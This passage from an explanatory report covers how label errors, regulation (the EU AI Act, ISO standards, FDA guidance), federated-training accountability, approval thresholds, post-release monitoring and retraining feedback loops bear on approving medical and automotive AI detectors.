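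Several interviewees described how instructions change on their way to the annotators. A university researcher said carmakers' requirements may not go directly to suppliers, and can be incomplete or altered by the time annotators get them. An expert at an annotation company said the company often revises its clients' guidelines, and that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand them. An engineer at a carmaker said teams doing their own annotation often pass on details in meetings and then forget them. Annotators often don't know what their labels are for.

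One project never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", and it was unclear whether somebody on a scooter counted. Suppose a carmaker means anyone who might enter the road, the supplier shortens this to "pedestrians", and the annotators skip scooter riders. If the carmaker then tests the detector on labels from the same supplier, the test labels will omit scooter riders too. Unless annotators can report the ambiguity, the next batch of labels will have the same gap.

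The study records experts' judgments and did not measure any model, so it can't show which of these errors does the most damage. Saeeda and colleagues also dropped error types that came up three times or fewer, which could exclude a rare but dangerous one. Four industry experts later reviewed the list. One compared it to the catalogs of failure modes that safety engineers already use, and another suggested adding each error's severity and probability. An approver would need both to decide which errors to fix first.

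### What laws and standards ask about data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems. Providers must examine where the data came from, how they labeled and cleaned it, and whether it has gaps or biases. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose, but the article sets no maximum error rate.

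*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices. By August 2027, the European Commission must also specify where existing product law already gives equal protection and can replace some of the requirements.

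A lung detector released before August 2028 would be exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An approver shouldn't rely on the exemption, because an earlier release date wouldn't make the detector safer.

Article 10 does not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicle safety to separate legislation, which is supposed to adopt corresponding requirements later. Industry standards address some of the same issues. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise without any fault. A detector that has learned to ignore scooter riders belongs under ISO 21448, because it is working as it was trained to. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning.

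The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance for developers who want to keep updating an AI-enabled device. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes which changes the developer will make and how it will assess them, and the guidance is not legally binding.

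Broader FDA guidance covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to test performance in representative populations, address bias and monitor devices after release. The guidance is still on an FDA agenda of documents to finalize.

None of these documents specifies what share of small lung collapses a detector must detect, so the hospitals have to set that minimum themselves and be able to justify it.

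### Who answers for a federated model?

A federated model is harder to audit than one trained on pooled data because each hospital can inspect only its own training images. Secure aggregation also hides the individual hospitals' model updates. If a patient at one hospital is injured because the shared model learned another hospital's labeling habits, the first hospital can't find the cause alone. There are few precedents, since real deployments are still rare in the published research.

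The hospitals should settle several things by contract before they start training:

- One organization acts as the provider, answers to regulators and can withdraw the model everywhere.
- Each hospital keeps a fixed copy of the images and labels it used, with a record of every change.
- The server stores the shared model from each round and a list of who took part.
- Every hospital runs the same label audit, and an outside auditor may visit and repeat it.

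With these records, the partners could retrain the model without hospital 1 and check whether the error disappears. This test requires fixed copies of the data. It is slow, and its result would be weak evidence if it also varied between random seeds.

The European Union also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and companies that supply components or services for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. It is less clear whether this covers a hospital that contributes only model updates, which is another reason to put the hospital's duties in a contract.

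Checking for bias is also difficult. The amended Act lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, including that no other party may access the data. Each hospital would therefore have to run the check on its own patients and share only the results. Hospital 4 has about 100 small collapses among its 5,000 X-rays, so some ethnic groups would have too few cases to show whether the model is biased, and sharing their counts might identify a patient.

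### An evidence file for approval

The developers should give the approver a file that somebody outside the project can check. The last column gives reasons to return it.

| Document | Contents | Reason to return it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Patients, machines, staff, and what happens with and without an alarm | It says only that the model "assists" doctors |
| Label history | Who or what made the labels, the definition, and every revision of the instructions | Nobody can produce the instructions that annotators used |
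| Label audit | Error rates by class and for dangerous subgroups | It gives only an overall error rate |
| Test results | Sensitivity and specificity by site, machine and subgroup, with intervals | Test and training labels share a source |
| Hazard table | The five steps for each serious hazard, with evidence | Nobody has tested the safeguard |
| Trial in practice | What staff did when the model raised an alarm and when it didn't | The developers tested only stored images |
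| Plan after release | Monitoring, retraining, withdrawal, and a named person in charge | Nobody has the authority to switch the model off |

Test results for each type of scanner matter even when the overall result is good. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centers. Models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol lost an average of 0.05 AUROC when tested on another.

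The trial can start with the detector scoring new X-rays while staff can't see the results, to check whether it works on current patients. A small group of doctors can then use the results, which shows whether they check unflagged images less carefully than before.

### When to refuse or restrict a model

The hospitals should set their limits before they see the test results. For example, they might let the detector sort the queue only if the 95% Wilson interval for the share of small collapses it catches has a lower end of at least 70%.

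The detector would have to catch 19 of 20 small collapses in the test set, or 79 of 100. A detector that truly catches 85% would pass the smaller test only about 18% of the time, but the larger one about 96%. Too small a test therefore leads the hospitals to reject good detectors, and if they ignored the interval to avoid this, they would approve bad ones.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The detector meets the limits for every site and subgroup, and the safeguards work | Approve it for those sites |
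| It meets them only at some hospitals or on some machines | Restrict it to those |
| It misses the limit for small collapses, but radiologists already read every image promptly | Allow it as a second check after the radiologist's own reading |
| The test labels aren't independent, or a serious hazard has no tested safeguard | Refuse it |

The detector that catches half of small collapses would fail the 70% limit. It could still help as a second check, because the radiologist would already have read the X-ray and an alarm could only prompt another look. The hospitals would need to make sure radiologists don't start reading less carefully because they expect the detector to catch their mistakes.

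Refusing a model isn't always safer than approving it, because patients are also injured when doctors work without a detector. A fair assessment compares the model with current practice, including the delays and missed collapses that already occur. A car that relies on a detector might be compared with the same car driven by a person, or with one that uses the detector only at low speeds. An approver who can't make this comparison should ask for a trial before deciding.

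### Monitoring when outcomes are late or missing

After release, the hospitals learn about false alarms quickly, because a doctor checks each flagged X-ray. They learn about missed collapses much later, if at all. Suppose staff look closely only at flagged images, and one missed collapse in ten comes to light, for example on a later CT scan.

| | Detector as approved | After it gets worse |
|---|---|---|
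| Collapses caught | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Collapses missed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed collapses that come to light | 100 | 200 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 98.9% | 97.6% |

The number of missed collapses doubles, but apparent sensitivity falls by only 1.3 points. The hospitals would get a better estimate if experts read a random sample of unflagged X-rays. In a monthly sample of 500, they would expect to find about 6 missed collapses at first and 11 after the detector got worse. Even if the detector hadn't changed, about 3% of months would show 11 or more by chance, so one such month should prompt a larger sample rather than immediate withdrawal of the detector. The experts should read slowly, because fast readers may overlook the same small collapses as the detector.

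The hospitals can also watch for changes that they can detect without outcome labels. In the table, the number of flagged images would fall from 10,800 to 9,800 a year if false alarms stayed at 1,800. A new machine or a change in the mix of patients could cause a similar drop, so a drop is a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the cause. The hospitals should track the number of flagged images separately for each hospital and machine.

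Outcomes can be misleading even when they are available. If an alarm leads to early treatment, a small collapse may never get worse, and the alarm can then look unnecessary in the patient's record. Obermeyer and colleagues faced the same problem because the program was meant to improve the health of people with high scores. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect from the program before using later health to judge the scores.

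*The HALO Model* (Zai, Adibuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals continuously monitor performance, safety, fairness, transparency and security, and use the results to decide whether to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw a model. The framework is conceptual and has no outcome data, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that such monitoring prevents harm. The EU AI Act will require a monitoring plan for high-risk systems, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

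### Retraining on the model's own decisions

The detector influences the labels of new X-rays, so retraining on them can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the hospitals record an image as "collapsed" if a doctor confirms an alarm or a collapse comes to light later, and as "healthy" otherwise. Of the 1,000 small collapses that the detector misses in a year, 900 would enter the next training set as healthy. The next detector would learn to miss similar collapses with more confidence, and its misses would add more wrong labels to the training set for the version after that. Pseudo-labels cause the same confirmation bias, but these labels look like medical records.

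The health-cost algorithm could create a similar loop. Patients with high scores get extra appointments, which cost money. In a later version trained on cost, that spending could count as evidence that they had needed the most help, while patients with low scores would continue to have low recorded costs.

To avoid this, the hospitals should record whether the person who labeled an image had seen the detector's output. Unflagged images that nobody has read carefully should count as unlabeled, not healthy. The random samples from monitoring can supply independent labels for both retraining and testing, as long as no patient appears in both sets.

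Each new version should then be tested against the old one on the same expert-read images, with separate results for each hospital and for small collapses. A change control plan can set the limits for this comparison in advance. If the new version does not meet them, the hospitals keep the old one, provided it still meets its own limits on current patients.
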